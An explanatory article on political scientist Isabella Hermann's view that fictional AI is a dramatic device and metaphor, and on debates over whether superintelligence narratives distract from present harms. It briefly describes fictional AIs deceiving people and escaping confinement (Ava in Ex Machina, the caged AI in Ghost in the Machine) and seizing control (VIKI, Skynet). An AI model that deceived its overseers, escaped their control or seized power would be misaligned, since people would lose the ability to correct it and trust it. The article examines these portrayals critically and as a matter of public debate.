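# Isabella Hermann on science fiction and the politics of AI governance

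## Who is Isabella Hermann, and what field does she work in?

Isabella Hermann is a German political scientist in Berlin. She argues that the robots and all-powerful computers of science fiction are dramatic devices and metaphors for human affairs, and poor guides to what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. In her view, people who treat them as forecasts lose sight of how governments and companies already use AI for scoring, nudging (steering people's choices, often without their noticing), discrimination, exploitation and surveillance.

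Hermann made her case most fully in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), an article in the journal *AI & Society*. She uses the term "science-fictional AI" for both the humanoid robots and the intelligent computer systems that appear in science fiction.

### From diplomacy to science fiction

Hermann studied international relations before she turned to AI. According to her profile at Speakerinnen, a directory of women speakers, she studied political science at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich from 2004 to 2008 and did her doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt between 2009 and 2014. In her thesis, *The relevance of respect in international relations* (2014), written under the name Hermann-Hoffmann, she examined how disrespect and disagreement over status made it possible for relations between the United States and Venezuela to deteriorate.

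An unsigned conference abstract, *Disrespect in the Current US-Venezuelan Relationship*, describes a dissertation on the language of Hugo Chávez, then Venezuela's president. The researcher, who reports six months of interviews in Caracas, argues that ordinary political interest explains why Chávez's government sought allies against American influence, but not why it used insults. The insults grew radical only after a failed coup in 2002 that, according to the abstract, the United States had indirectly supported. The researcher concludes that Venezuela was responding to what it felt as disrespect and showing that a coup could not get rid of the Chávez project. In *A Question of Status Misperceptions* (2015), Hermann traced the quarrel to a basic disagreement between the two countries about Venezuela's identity.

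Hermann's earlier work wasn't about machines, but she carried its method into her later work. As a constructivist, she thought that states act on ideas about themselves and each other as well as on material interests, and she studied those ideas through the language people used. In *Boundaries and Otherness in Science Fiction* (2018), she asked similar questions about the films *Equilibrium*, *Code 46*, *Children of Men* and *District 9*. She observed that film-makers can invent any world they like, yet they still fill it with borders and with outsiders to keep behind them. She also granted that the genre lets people "play through future challenges that might really happen", but she was more critical a month later, when she wrote about AI.

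Hermann worked as a desk officer at a political foundation and as a consultant at a political advisory firm before joining the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. There she coordinated a research group on responsibility, machine learning and AI from 2018 to 2021. The group brought together several disciplines to study the ethical problems of AI and draft recommendations.

In her first year there she wrote *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an essay for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. It opens with Aya Jaff, a programmer who works with machine learning. When Jaff talks about her job, people at first imagine that she builds Hollywood robots that might take over the world, but she writes programs that optimize very specific tasks. Hermann then asks whether films could teach people how to deal with AI, since they have already played through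 its major issues, and answers "Unfortunately not." She would rather readers think about predictive policing in the United States, where software that has learned from past data directs the police to members of groups they used to regard as criminal, mostly African Americans.

Her later positions were closer to the study of futures. In 2021 she was programme director of the Present Futures Forum at the Technical University of Berlin, and since 2022 she has sat on the board of the foundation Stiftung Zukunft Berlin. She has published two books in German, an introduction to science fiction and a study of hopeful stories about flawed futures. In March 2026 she joined the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society, as an associate researcher until September 2027. According to her page there, she is studying how "desirable digital futures" in science fiction literature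 can serve as a resource for democratic digital transformation.

In that project, Hermann uses fiction to help with technology policy, though she had earlier warned people against treating it as information about technology. The two positions are compatible because a novel can help people work out what they would want from software, even though it is weak evidence about what software will be able to do in twenty years.

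### Her public role

Much of Hermann's audience is outside universities. From 2023 to 2025 she and the novelist Aiki Mira hosted *Das war morgen* ("That was tomorrow"), a podcast from the public broadcaster SWR that presents German science fiction radio plays from the 1960s to the 1990s. The hosts discuss how topical the plays' visions of the future still are. Subjects include AI, the climate crisis and nuclear waste, according to the programme description reproduced by My Podcast Data. Among the plays are *Ausbruch* (1973), in which a scientist notices that he is trapped in a simulation, and *Die Prüfung* (1977), in which a citizen will not accept that the state decides when he dies.

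The format suits Hermann's theory rather well. A 1977 play about state-appointed deaths was wrong as a forecast, but a listener can still hear it as a play about how much of a person's life a government may claim, the kind of interpretation her approach favours.

Hermann put the idea most briefly on *The New Abnormal*, a podcast by the futurist Sean Pillot de Chenecey. In his summary of her view, science fiction provides a "commentary on the present from the future", and its stories move between the realistically imaginable and the metaphorical. She does not deny that the genre draws on real science, but she holds that each story has both levels and criticizes people who stop at the realistic one.

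Some of her hosts are more interested in that first level. Thomas Ramge, who presents the podcast of SPRIND, the German federal agency for disruptive innovation, discussed with her which science fiction ideas have become reality. In 2022 and 2023, the schoolbook publisher Westermann engaged her for a campaign called "Education from the Future", whose blurb says science fiction has often laid the ground for pioneering inventions. Hermann partly agrees. In her 2021 article, she accepts fictional AI as inspiration for engineers and as a thought experiment for philosophers, and objects only to its use as a forecast.

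Hermann wrote *Die Doppelblind-Mission* (2021) with the science fiction author Tom Turtschi for a magazine issue on AI and war. Turtschi supplied a story and Hermann the analysis around it. She asks there why we should approach AI in war through science fiction if the genre does not map out concrete future scenarios and mostly isn't meant to. She answers "Genau deswegen!" (for exactly that reason). Science fiction offers stories, and she wants to use them as stories.

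Her work has also brought her into contact with policymakers. In 2020 she moderated a discussion on AI in the workplace and in medicine for the German government's press office and the Einstein Foundation Berlin. Scientists, entrepreneurs and two federal state secretaries took part. According to the event's description, talk about AI was caught between promise and damnation, and opinions were taking the place of knowledge. Her own criticism is similar. A year later she designed the Anti-Dystopian Congress, a two-day online event for five Goethe-Instituts in Eastern Europe, in memory of the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. Its premise was that the future will be imperfect and chaotic but that people can still improve it. She calls stories with that outlook "anti-dystopia", and they later became the subject of her second book.

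### The study of AI narratives

Hermann both draws on and challenges the research field called AI narratives. She uses "narrative" to mean any cultural artefact that tells a story and in doing so conveys a point of view or a set of values. An AI narrative is one that features intelligent machines. She takes that definition from *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The field covers factual stories as well as invented ones, so science-fictional AI is a large part of its material but not all of it.

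Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two of the field's leading scholars, published an article on hopes and fears for intelligent machines in 2019 and, with Sarah Dillon, edited a book on the history of stories about such machines in 2020. According to Hermann, they hold that these stories reflect what people hope and fear from the technology. The stories may then affect the technology itself, because they influence the developers who build it, the public that accepts or rejects it, and the policymakers who regulate it.

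As evidence about the public, Hermann cites a representative 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked people to name the best-known and the most influential AIs in science fiction. The Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT, the android Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot* ranked highest in both categories. All of them have human traits, superhuman powers or consciousness. She also quotes a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, which wrote in 2018 that AI in popular culture was "light-years away from the often more complex and mundane reality". The committee thought a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot.

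The article's example involving policymakers is the humanoid robot Sophia. Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen in 2017, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, met it for a conversation event the following year. Hermann notes that Sophia's actions are limited and scripted. A government that wanted publicity would have reason enough to do the same, even if films had not influenced it. Similarly, the survey measures how famous certain characters are, but not whether their fame has changed anyone's vote, product or law.

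Hermann writes that *if* AI narratives influence research, public uptake and regulation, then reading fictional AI too literally can mislead. She takes the premise that stories have this influence from the field she criticizes. If stories turn out to have little effect on what people do about AI, literal readings would still be bad criticism, but they would do much less political damage.

Hermann disagrees with Cave and Dihal about the remedy. They want stories about intelligent machines to "broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann accepts this goal for science communication, which is meant to inform, but rejects it for fiction and would rather change how people read. She argues that such accuracy would impoverish the genre and give novelists and directors a responsibility that belongs to politicians, scientists and science communicators.

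### Four terms

Her account of reading depends on the word *trope*, a recurring theme or device in a genre. One example is the machine that turns on the people who built it, such as Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films. A trope can wear out and become a cliché. Hermann explains how AI became one by drawing on the critic Darko Suvin, who held that every science fiction story starts from a "novum", a new thing that sets the story's world apart from ours. The novum has to make sense by the rules of science inside the story but need not be possible in reality, so a film can include a conscious robot without implying that engineers could build one.

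Together, these devices form the *mega-text*, the shared stock of images and meanings that science fiction has built up over time and that practised readers and viewers bring to each new work. *Ex Machina* (2015) is a film about a programmer who falls for a robot called Ava. Its makers had to take the mega-text into account when they designed her, so they avoided metal, which was associated with the robot in *Metropolis*, gold, which was associated with C-3PO in *Star Wars*, and white plastic, which a Björk music video had used. Hermann borrows the critic Damien Broderick's idea that people who know the mega-text well are its "native speakers". She worries about people without that background, because they may see only a dangerous machine.

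*Technology assessment* is research that informs political decisions by studying the likely consequences of a technology. Someone assessing predictive policing software, for instance, would want to know which records it had learned from and which neighbourhoods would see more patrols as a result, ideally before a city bought it. A film can show many consequences of a technology without assessing them, because a screenwriter picks the ones that make the best plot and has no duty to ask how probable they are.

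*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. Hermann's example is Günther, a robot in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short drama that *The Guardian* released in 2017. While a company representative, a programmer and an ethicist discuss whether anyone can program him with safeguards against turning evil, Günther becomes superintelligent and leaves for a higher plane. Outside fiction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has seriously warned that a superintelligence may arrive. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), Hermann groups warnings like his with Skynet and the machine god of *The Matrix* as cautionary tales with the same themes. That similarity isn't enough to dismiss Bostrom's warning, because a prediction can resemble a film and still be correct.

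## What does she think stories about AI are really about?

Hermann thinks that stories about AI are mostly about how people treat those they regard as lesser, and what it is like to live under unaccountable power. She made this argument to AI researchers in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, a one-page letter published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2020. In it, she read *Ex Machina* as a film about men who feel threatened by intelligent women, not by robots. She also discussed the robot workers of *I, Robot* and the replicants of *Blade Runner*, who are bioengineered and so not AI in the strict sense. People in both films treat these workers as slaves, which Hermann connected to the fear of oppression in an economy run for profit, and to colonialism and racism.

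She worked the argument out a year later in her *AI & Society* article. She argues that writers want to tell dramatic stories and that those stories need certain kinds of machine, rather than that existing or expected AI inspires the stories. Science-fictional AI is therefore both a dramatic device and a metaphor.

### The plot decides what the machine can do

Her theory of the dramatic device is easiest to see in casting. If the plot requires a robot that nobody can tell from a human, a human has to play it. The robot's mobile face, natural walk and apparent feelings then come from the actor, not from engineering. Actors play the robot boy David in *A.I.* and the android Data, and an actress voices Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. *Ex Machina* only works if viewers first understand that Ava is a robot and then stop thinking about it.

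Hermann borrows the term "cinematic science" from the film scholar J. P. Telotte, who uses it for the technical skill that makes impossible things look real. She points out that the robot Sonny in *I, Robot* was state of the art in computer animation but not in robotics. She also quotes the director Willi Kubica, whose reason for putting a learning machine in a film is good but has nothing to do with how machine learning works. He told a panel in 2019 that an AI that learns and adapts is "the perfect thing to have for a story", because a character should learn something on its journey.

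All this explains why fictional machines have the powers they do, but it doesn't show that real machines will lack them. A screenwriter gives a robot fluent speech because the scene needs dialogue, but engineers may build machines that speak fluently for other reasons.

### Robots as outsiders, systems as rulers

Hermann distinguishes two common storylines, each with its own metaphor. In the first, a robot with a body tries to become more human. Such robots usually want people to accept them as equals, and they can therefore represent anyone who lacks equal rights or status. On this reading, Data shows what it means to be accepted as a full human being.

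In the second storyline, a computer system tries to rule humanity. Skynet and VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, represent the helplessness of individuals before structures far above them, and film-makers often add references to colonialism or totalitarian regimes. In her 2024 essay, Hermann describes Skynet and the machine god of *The Matrix* as images of oppressive government under which dissent is impossible. She notes in the 2021 article that the comparison also works in reverse, so a reader of Kafka's *The Trial* can see its opaque, unaccountable court as a black-box AI.

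Hermann thinks both storylines express a much older wish and fear: the wish to create a living being and the fear that it will get out of control. Isaac Asimov called this the "Frankenstein complex", and she traces it back through Mary Shelley's novel to the Golem of Jewish legend and to ancient myth.

HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shows a difficulty with reading fictional AI as a metaphor. Hermann cites a reading in which HAL stands for organizations that can't admit their flaws and blame "human error" instead. The film's director, Stanley Kubrick, had something more literal in mind. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan quotes him as saying that he wanted to convey a world, soon to be ours, of "machine entities who have as much, or more, intelligence as human beings". He had consulted I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, two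 scientists who predicted such machines. A film can mean more than its director intended, so a viewer may still see a defensive bureaucracy in HAL, but the forecast was part of the film too. Hermann's wording allows for this, since she writes that what happens in a science fiction story is "not necessarily" what the story is about.

### Ex Machina, A.I. and I, Robot

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, who owns a dominant internet company, builds a robot called Ava using the company's data on human interaction. He brings in Caleb, a shy employee, to test how human she is. Ava makes Caleb fall in love with her, fools both men and escapes. Hermann grants that an AI that learns from huge amounts of human social data might well manipulate people. She finds the rest implausible, above all that one man could have secretly built a series of such robots alone in a spotless laboratory in the wilderness. She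 worries instead about software that people never see and that others use for their own commercial or political ends.

In her view, the film is about men's control of women. Ava is like Pygmalion's statue, which came to life to be its maker's wife, and like Alexa, Siri and Cortana, the digital assistants that companies feminized to suit developers and users. Critics agree that the film begins with the objectification of women but disagree about how it treats the subject. A critic in *Wired* complained that the only female lead is there to arouse the male lead, who can switch her off. A critic in *Vulture* replied, in effect, that this was the point, because Ava is born into a "literally patriarchal system" that values her by how men respond to her.

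Hermann doesn't settle the dispute, but she says the film is about gender and sexism today whichever side is right. So her method can identify a film's subject without establishing the film's position on it. Identifying the subject is enough to show that a discussion of whether Ava is conscious misses something, but it doesn't show that the film is an argument against sexism.

In Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), set in the twenty-second century, a couple whose son is in a coma take in David, a robot boy who needs his mother's love once he has been imprinted. When the son recovers, they abandon David. He goes looking for the Blue Fairy from *Pinocchio*, hoping to win his mother back, and two thousand years later, when humans are extinct, advanced robots give him one day with a simulation of her. The scholar Seo-Young Chu reads the film as easing the way for robot rights, an idea Hermann rejects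 as a distraction from the rights of humans.

She concentrates on the scene in which a crowd watches discarded robots being tortured in a kind of Roman colosseum. The robots represent all the victims of human cruelty, and David represents a child's fear of abandonment, a recurring theme in Spielberg's work. The film shows humans failing to be humane, and Hermann doesn't count it as a case of the Frankenstein complex because its robots neither outsmart nor threaten anybody.

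Heffernan agrees that the robots can represent a dehumanized underclass, but she also reads *A.I.* as a film about the AI industry. In the film, rising seas have flooded New York, and the company that makes David is looking for an untapped market in robots that love. David insists that "stories are real", and Heffernan thinks the industry makes the same mistake. Hermann's theory allows for a metaphor about technology, or at least about the people who sell it, because she says science fiction reflects on society both in relation to technology and beyond it. In her own readings, she mostly discusses society beyond technology.

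*I, Robot* (2004) is set in 2035, when robots serve humans in every part of life. Hermann reads it as a story about slavery and inequality in an economy driven by profit. Race matters too, because the new service robots are white and the hero is a Black detective. She cites a reading in which his reconciliation with Sonny, the one "unique" white robot, is a parable of white antiracism. Cave and Dihal have argued that white machines let people imagine a white utopia from which people of colour have disappeared. Hermann looks for symbols elsewhere, but here she gives a more ordinary explanation. She says film and television have long marginalised people of colour, and that newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans* cast robots more diversely because the industry has changed.

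VIKI is her example of the ruling system. It concludes that people, who wage wars and poison the Earth, can't be trusted with their own survival, so it seizes control and is ready to sacrifice some of them for the rest. The film-makers took this from Asimov's "Zeroth Law", under which a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. Hermann reads VIKI as a critique of excessive utilitarian thinking, which adds up everyone's welfare and disregards what happens to individuals. She warns engineers against using Asimov's laws as a guide to building ethical machines, because he invented them to produce plots that depend on the laws failing.

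VIKI is the hardest of her examples to treat only as a metaphor. An engineer can describe how a machine might carry out an order to protect humanity in a way nobody wanted, without mentioning utilitarianism or the film. The Center for AI Safety, which Heffernan quotes critically, warns that AIs "could optimise flawed objectives". VIKI can illustrate that warning and also be a critique of utilitarianism.

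Hermann selected these three films because films make AI visible, because all three reached a wide international audience, and because Cave and Dihal had already analysed them. She kept mainly to Western examples because they are prominent worldwide. In a footnote she sets aside examples that fit neither storyline, including the robots TARS and CASE in *Interstellar* and the digital pets in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. This selection suits an argument about what a mass audience sees, but it doesn't support conclusions about science fiction as a whole. She also looked for robots who want to be human and systems that want to rule, so it is unsurprising that she found outsiders and tyrants.

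### Why documentaries should follow different rules

Hermann is much stricter with films that are supposed to inform. *Ghost in the Machine* (2019) is a short documentary about whether machines could become conscious, made by the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge. It alternates interviews with experts and a fictional story in which researchers test an AI for consciousness, emotions and a will to survive. The AI, played by a child, tries to trick the lead researcher into letting it out of its cage.

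Hermann strongly suspects that the science film was modelled on *Ex Machina*. She argues that a human actress makes sense as Ava because *Ex Machina* is a drama about humans. But she can't see what a science film gains from a child with a mind of its own, which may lead viewers to forget that people build AI systems. Her other example is *The Intelligence Explosion*, the drama about the robot Günther. She objects less to its story than to *The Guardian* marketing it as part of a series on science in daily life that raised "important questions about the ethics of artificial intelligence".

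She infers the films' effect on viewers from their content, and two films are a small basis for a complaint about science communication. The *Ghost in the Machine* filmmakers could also reply that their subject was consciousness and that they included the child to make people think about it. Her point about labelling is stronger, because viewers have less reason to expect invention in a documentary than in a thriller.

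This distinction is also what separates her from Cave and Dihal. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs of a hope and a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
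| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

VIKI fits under "uprising" well enough, but the label leaves out slavery, race and utilitarianism, which are most of what interests Hermann. Heffernan similarly complains that such broad categories lose the history of each story, and that Cave and Dihal mix fiction with nonfiction as if there were no difference.

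Hermann is a little unfair to the field, though, when she says that it understands AI narratives as serious representations of what real AI can do. Cave and Dihal write that these perceptions "may be quite detached from the reality of the technology". They want more accurate stories because they think the existing ones are inaccurate and influential. The disagreement is about whether novelists and directors should have to fix this. Hermann argues that they shouldn't, citing Suvin, who accepted forecasting as a legitimate use of science fiction so long as it stayed strictly secondary. He warned that once people forget that, they begin to demand scientific accuracy from art.

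### Scientists as literal readers

Hermann worries most about audiences who don't know the genre, while Heffernan, who cites her approvingly, criticizes the founders of AI. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Erewhon* is a satire in which people are so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy 271 years' worth of inventions. Butler described the reasoning in that episode as a "specious misuse of analogy". In the 1960s I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, speculated about an ultraintelligent machine and wrote that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

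Heffernan concludes that the fear of superintelligence comes from fiction, not science. Her evidence shows that Turing knew Butler's *Erewhon* and misjudged its tone, or chose to ignore it, but not that his expectation depended on the novel. He also gave his own reasons, such as that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and whether those reasons are good doesn't depend on what Butler meant. Hermann's position, that a film is poor evidence about AI, is more moderate and easier to defend.

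Others share her complaint about worn-out robots but want new stories to replace them. In 2018 Arizona State University and the think tank New America started a project to use science fiction as a tool for technology policy. *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018) said that people "keep recycling hopes and fears" from *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. Hudson, Finn and Wylie describe the work in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* (2023). They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent stories about AI. They then commissioned six new stories about intelligence and justice, with nonfiction essays in response, which appeared in *Slate*'s Future Tense Fiction series in 2019 and 2020.

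Hudson and colleagues found that people struggle to say where a machine's intelligence begins and ends and how far it acts on its own, and therefore find AI hard to govern. Hermann would rather teach people to read the old stories differently than commission new ones, but she has little reason to object to this project. It doesn't require the whole genre to become realistic, and pairing a story with an essay fits her division of labour, because the essayist can inform readers.

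### From two readings to a continuum

In her introductory book *Science-Fiction zur Einführung* (2023), Hermann extended the theory to the whole genre. One of its three long thematic chapters covers robots and AI, and the others cover the conquest of space and climate change and environmental disasters. In his review *Zwischen Metapher und Möglichkeit* (2024), the literary scholar Niels Penke writes that Hermann treats science fiction as a magnifying glass that offers no quick solutions but opens up room to imagine future lives. On robots and AI, he mentions her criticism of technology that carries gender stereotypes, from Pygmalion to the "fembots" of recent films.

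The book's main idea is that stories fall along a continuum. At one end are stories about what is scientifically conceivable and the political arrangements that might go with it. At the other end are stories that are less real possibilities than images of present-day wrongs, exaggerated to make them clearer. *Blade Runner* belongs at this second end because it describes the time when it was made.

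Penke finds the model hard to follow. He says Hermann speaks of a continuum but mostly treats the matter as an either-or. He also thinks the two descriptions are compatible, because one form can do both. He would instead distinguish a technical perspective from a social one concerned with who benefits from a decision and who loses by it.

He has a point, because a story on a line can only move towards metaphor by moving away from possibility. Yet *Ex Machina* is about sexism and, by Hermann's own account, also raises a relevant question about AI that learns to manipulate. Two separate scales would fit it better. Hermann includes a better image in the same book, taken from the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, of science fiction as a three-dimensional picture in which a possible future and a metaphor for the present are visible together.

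In July 2026, *TATuP*, a journal for technology assessment, published an issue on science fiction that Hermann edited with the futurologist Wenzel Mehnert and three others. The five editors' introduction, *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (2026), uses her continuum again, placing the articles between its two poles. The editors also say that science fiction does several things "at once", which partly answers Penke's objection.

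Hermann wrote in 2021 that science fiction is not technology assessment, but in the introduction she and her co-authors accept that it can work as "narrative technology assessment". They still distinguish the two methods. Assessors compare several plausible scenarios so that officials can choose between courses of action, while a novelist builds a single world in as much detail as possible and gives a sense of how individuals would live with the technology. The issue also covers Chinese fiction, which her 2021 film sample left out.

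Mehnert and colleagues add that companies use science fiction to steer what people expect, a point largely missing from the earlier theory. Elon Musk's Cybertruck refers to cyberpunk, and to *Blade Runner* in particular. During a presentation of ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "her". In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (2026), published in the same issue, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert quote Altman as saying that "Sci-Fi has been talking about this for a very long time". They object that he treats the stories as predictions of a product and drops their social criticism.

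*Her* is an example of what gets lost. In 2021 Hermann grouped Samantha with the feminized assistants that companies design to please their users. At the end of the film, Samantha outgrows her user and leaves him. Altman's one-word post evokes her charming voice but not her departure. Customers who know the genre well might notice the omission, but it would be odd to conclude that Altman didn't understand the film.

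## Do stories of superintelligence and killer robots distract from present harms?

Hermann's main objection to literal readings is political. She thinks that people who worry about a machine takeover pay less attention to what AI already does to them. She has never set this distraction argument out step by step, but it can be put together from her texts:

1. A good plot needs a machine with a will of its own or with total power. In her 2018 essay for HIIG, Hermann wrote that AI in such stories "must become almighty, magical or mystical".
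2. The public and policymakers take this for fact. In 2018 she pointed to media that illustrate articles on AI with the Terminator or Ava. In 2021 she wrote, more cautiously, that literal readings "might mislead the public as well as policy makers".
3. People then discuss the wrong questions, such as whether machines will take over or deserve rights. The part about rights comes from the 2021 article.
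4. The harms AI does now get less attention. Both texts make this claim, and a subheading in the 2018 essay puts it flatly: "Science-fiction distracts from the real challenges of AI".

The harms Hermann has in mind don't make good films. An internal Amazon recruiting tool learned from past data to treat men as the best candidates for technical jobs. Poorly protected workers, mostly in the Global South, do the small online tasks that supply AI systems with data, and some suffer psychological damage from the violent material they have to watch as content moderators. Hermann thinks literal readings of science fiction also hide the opportunities of AI, for instance in health and agriculture.

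Hermann explains how this happens with a term from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people behind an AI system, such as the researchers who build it, the managers who decide where to use it and the staff who monitor and repair it. Anyone who forgets these people can easily believe that the system developed by itself. Hermann says that fictional machines with minds of their own encourage that belief.

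By 2024 Hermann had a different target and was less certain. In an essay for the journal *Elephant in the Lab*, she discussed warnings from scientists and executives, including the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She wrote that it was still debated whether these warnings are "more than just a marketing ploy and distraction from real-world issues", and named privacy, copyright and labour conditions as those issues. She added that some of the people who warn against unrestricted AI development are working on it themselves, which the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype".

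A film and a signed statement could distract people in quite different ways, so evidence about one doesn't settle the matter for the other.

### Robot rights and Sophia

Hermann develops the argument most fully for robot rights, which she dismissed in her discussion of *A.I.* as a distraction from human rights and people's welfare. Her example of where talk of robot rights leads is Sophia, a scripted machine that seemed to have more "rights" than Saudi women after Saudi Arabia gave it citizenship.

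Hermann would rather ask how to deal with machines that simulate emotions convincingly and so manipulate people for the benefit of others. Entrepreneurs and developers choose to build machines in human shape, usually for economic reasons. She also quotes Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who say that the robot rights debate is about "first world problems" and neglects biased machines, exploited workers and the loss of privacy.

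Saudi Arabia's decision to make the robot Sophia a citizen is a better example of hypocrisy than of distraction. Saudi women lost nothing by it, and the contrast between the robot's status and theirs gave critics, including Hermann, a memorable way to bring up women's rights. A parliament that debated robot rights and then had no time left to discuss content moderators would be a convincing case of distraction, but Hermann doesn't offer one. Her point about simulated emotions is stronger because it doesn't depend on attention being limited. If people believe that a machine has feelings, its owner can manipulate them more easily.

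### Do films change what people think?

Hermann has little evidence that the public takes fictional AI for fact. The House of Lords committee was giving only its opinion of what people imagine when it excused non-specialists for picturing a humanoid robot. The German Informatics Society did run a poll, but it asked which intelligent machines people knew from films, books or comics. According to *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, 76% of Germans aged 16 and over named the Terminator.

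Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 1,004 people for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), and 20% of them believed that machines would take over the world. A quarter expected AI not to work. If this sample is comparable to the one asked about the Terminator, more than half of the population know him but don't expect a takeover.

People who work on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, often suspect that films matter more than this. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on these weapons and wonders whether anyone would fear them if the *Terminator* films didn't exist.

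The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested that suspicion and described the results on Good Authority, a politics site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind. The researchers also checked whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

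Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

This is awkward for Hermann, who worries most about people who don't know the genre, because the effect appeared among its "native speakers", at least as measured by how many films they had watched. These fans may differ from other people in ways unrelated to films. Most experiments on the subject also use American respondents, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, the fans opposed a real kind of weapon, so if films influenced them, the films drew their attention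 to a real use of AI rather than away from it.

Watching a whole film may affect people more than answering a question about one. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward. Their understanding was not necessarily more accurate, because, as Hermann would point out, human actors often play the robots in such films.

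### A story about killer robots

Hermann treats AI in war as a real issue. *Die Doppelblind-Mission*, by Hermann and Turtschi, describes a soldier who wears virtual reality goggles and a cap of electrodes and steers a small armed drone through a foggy valley. She shoots eyeless monsters for points. When they surround the drone, she switches its swarm of poisonous mechanical spiders to autonomous mode. Afterwards an officer tells her that the exercise may have been a real attack, since neither soldiers nor commanders are allowed to know which missions are simulations. The last part describes the same events from the valley, where the monsters turn out to be a peaceful people who find their way by echo. One of the spiders kills a girl's father beside her.

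In her commentary, Hermann says that drones, swarm research and the use of games in warfare already exist, and that AI plays a part in each. But she reads the ending as a war over resources, in which a government uses propaganda and false information to get its soldiers to kill. The technology makes this worse but isn't the main cause. Sociotechnical blindness is military policy here, because a soldier who thinks she is playing a game needn't ask who the victims are.

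So a story about killer robots can draw readers' attention to the people who give the orders. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 essay's unqualified claim that science fiction distracts, but it fits Hermann's later view that the damage comes from how people read such stories.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared Hermann's suspicion that stories of superintelligence may distract from pressing present-day issues. The worry is common, but it may be mistaken, because people who fear an AI takeover might go on worrying about everything else as well.

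Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate risks or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be.

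The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe. One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In a news release from the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

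This is good evidence against distraction in individual people, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because five headlines are little exposure compared with four decades of *Terminator* films. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' agendas as an open question.

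*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an institutional version of the argument from the popular media and examines it. In that version, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and turns legislators' attention to the future, and present harms are neglected as a result.

They found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation, and more money could in any case pay for work on both kinds of risk. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics, politicians and others who don't share their interests. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he has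 a side in this dispute. The lack of evidence for distraction doesn't rule it out, but the people who claim it is happening still need to provide some.

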